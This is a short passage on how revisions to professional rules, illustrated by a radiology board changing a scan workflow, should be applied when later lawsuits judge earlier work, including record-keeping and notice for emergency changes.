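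Revisions reduce certainty less if professionals know when they will happen and how earlier work will be judged. A patient may sue in 2030 over a scan from 2027, after the board has changed the workflow three times. The court should apply the version in force on the day of the scan, and the radiologist should record which version that was. Emergency changes should take effect sooner, but only for work done after the radiologist receives notice.
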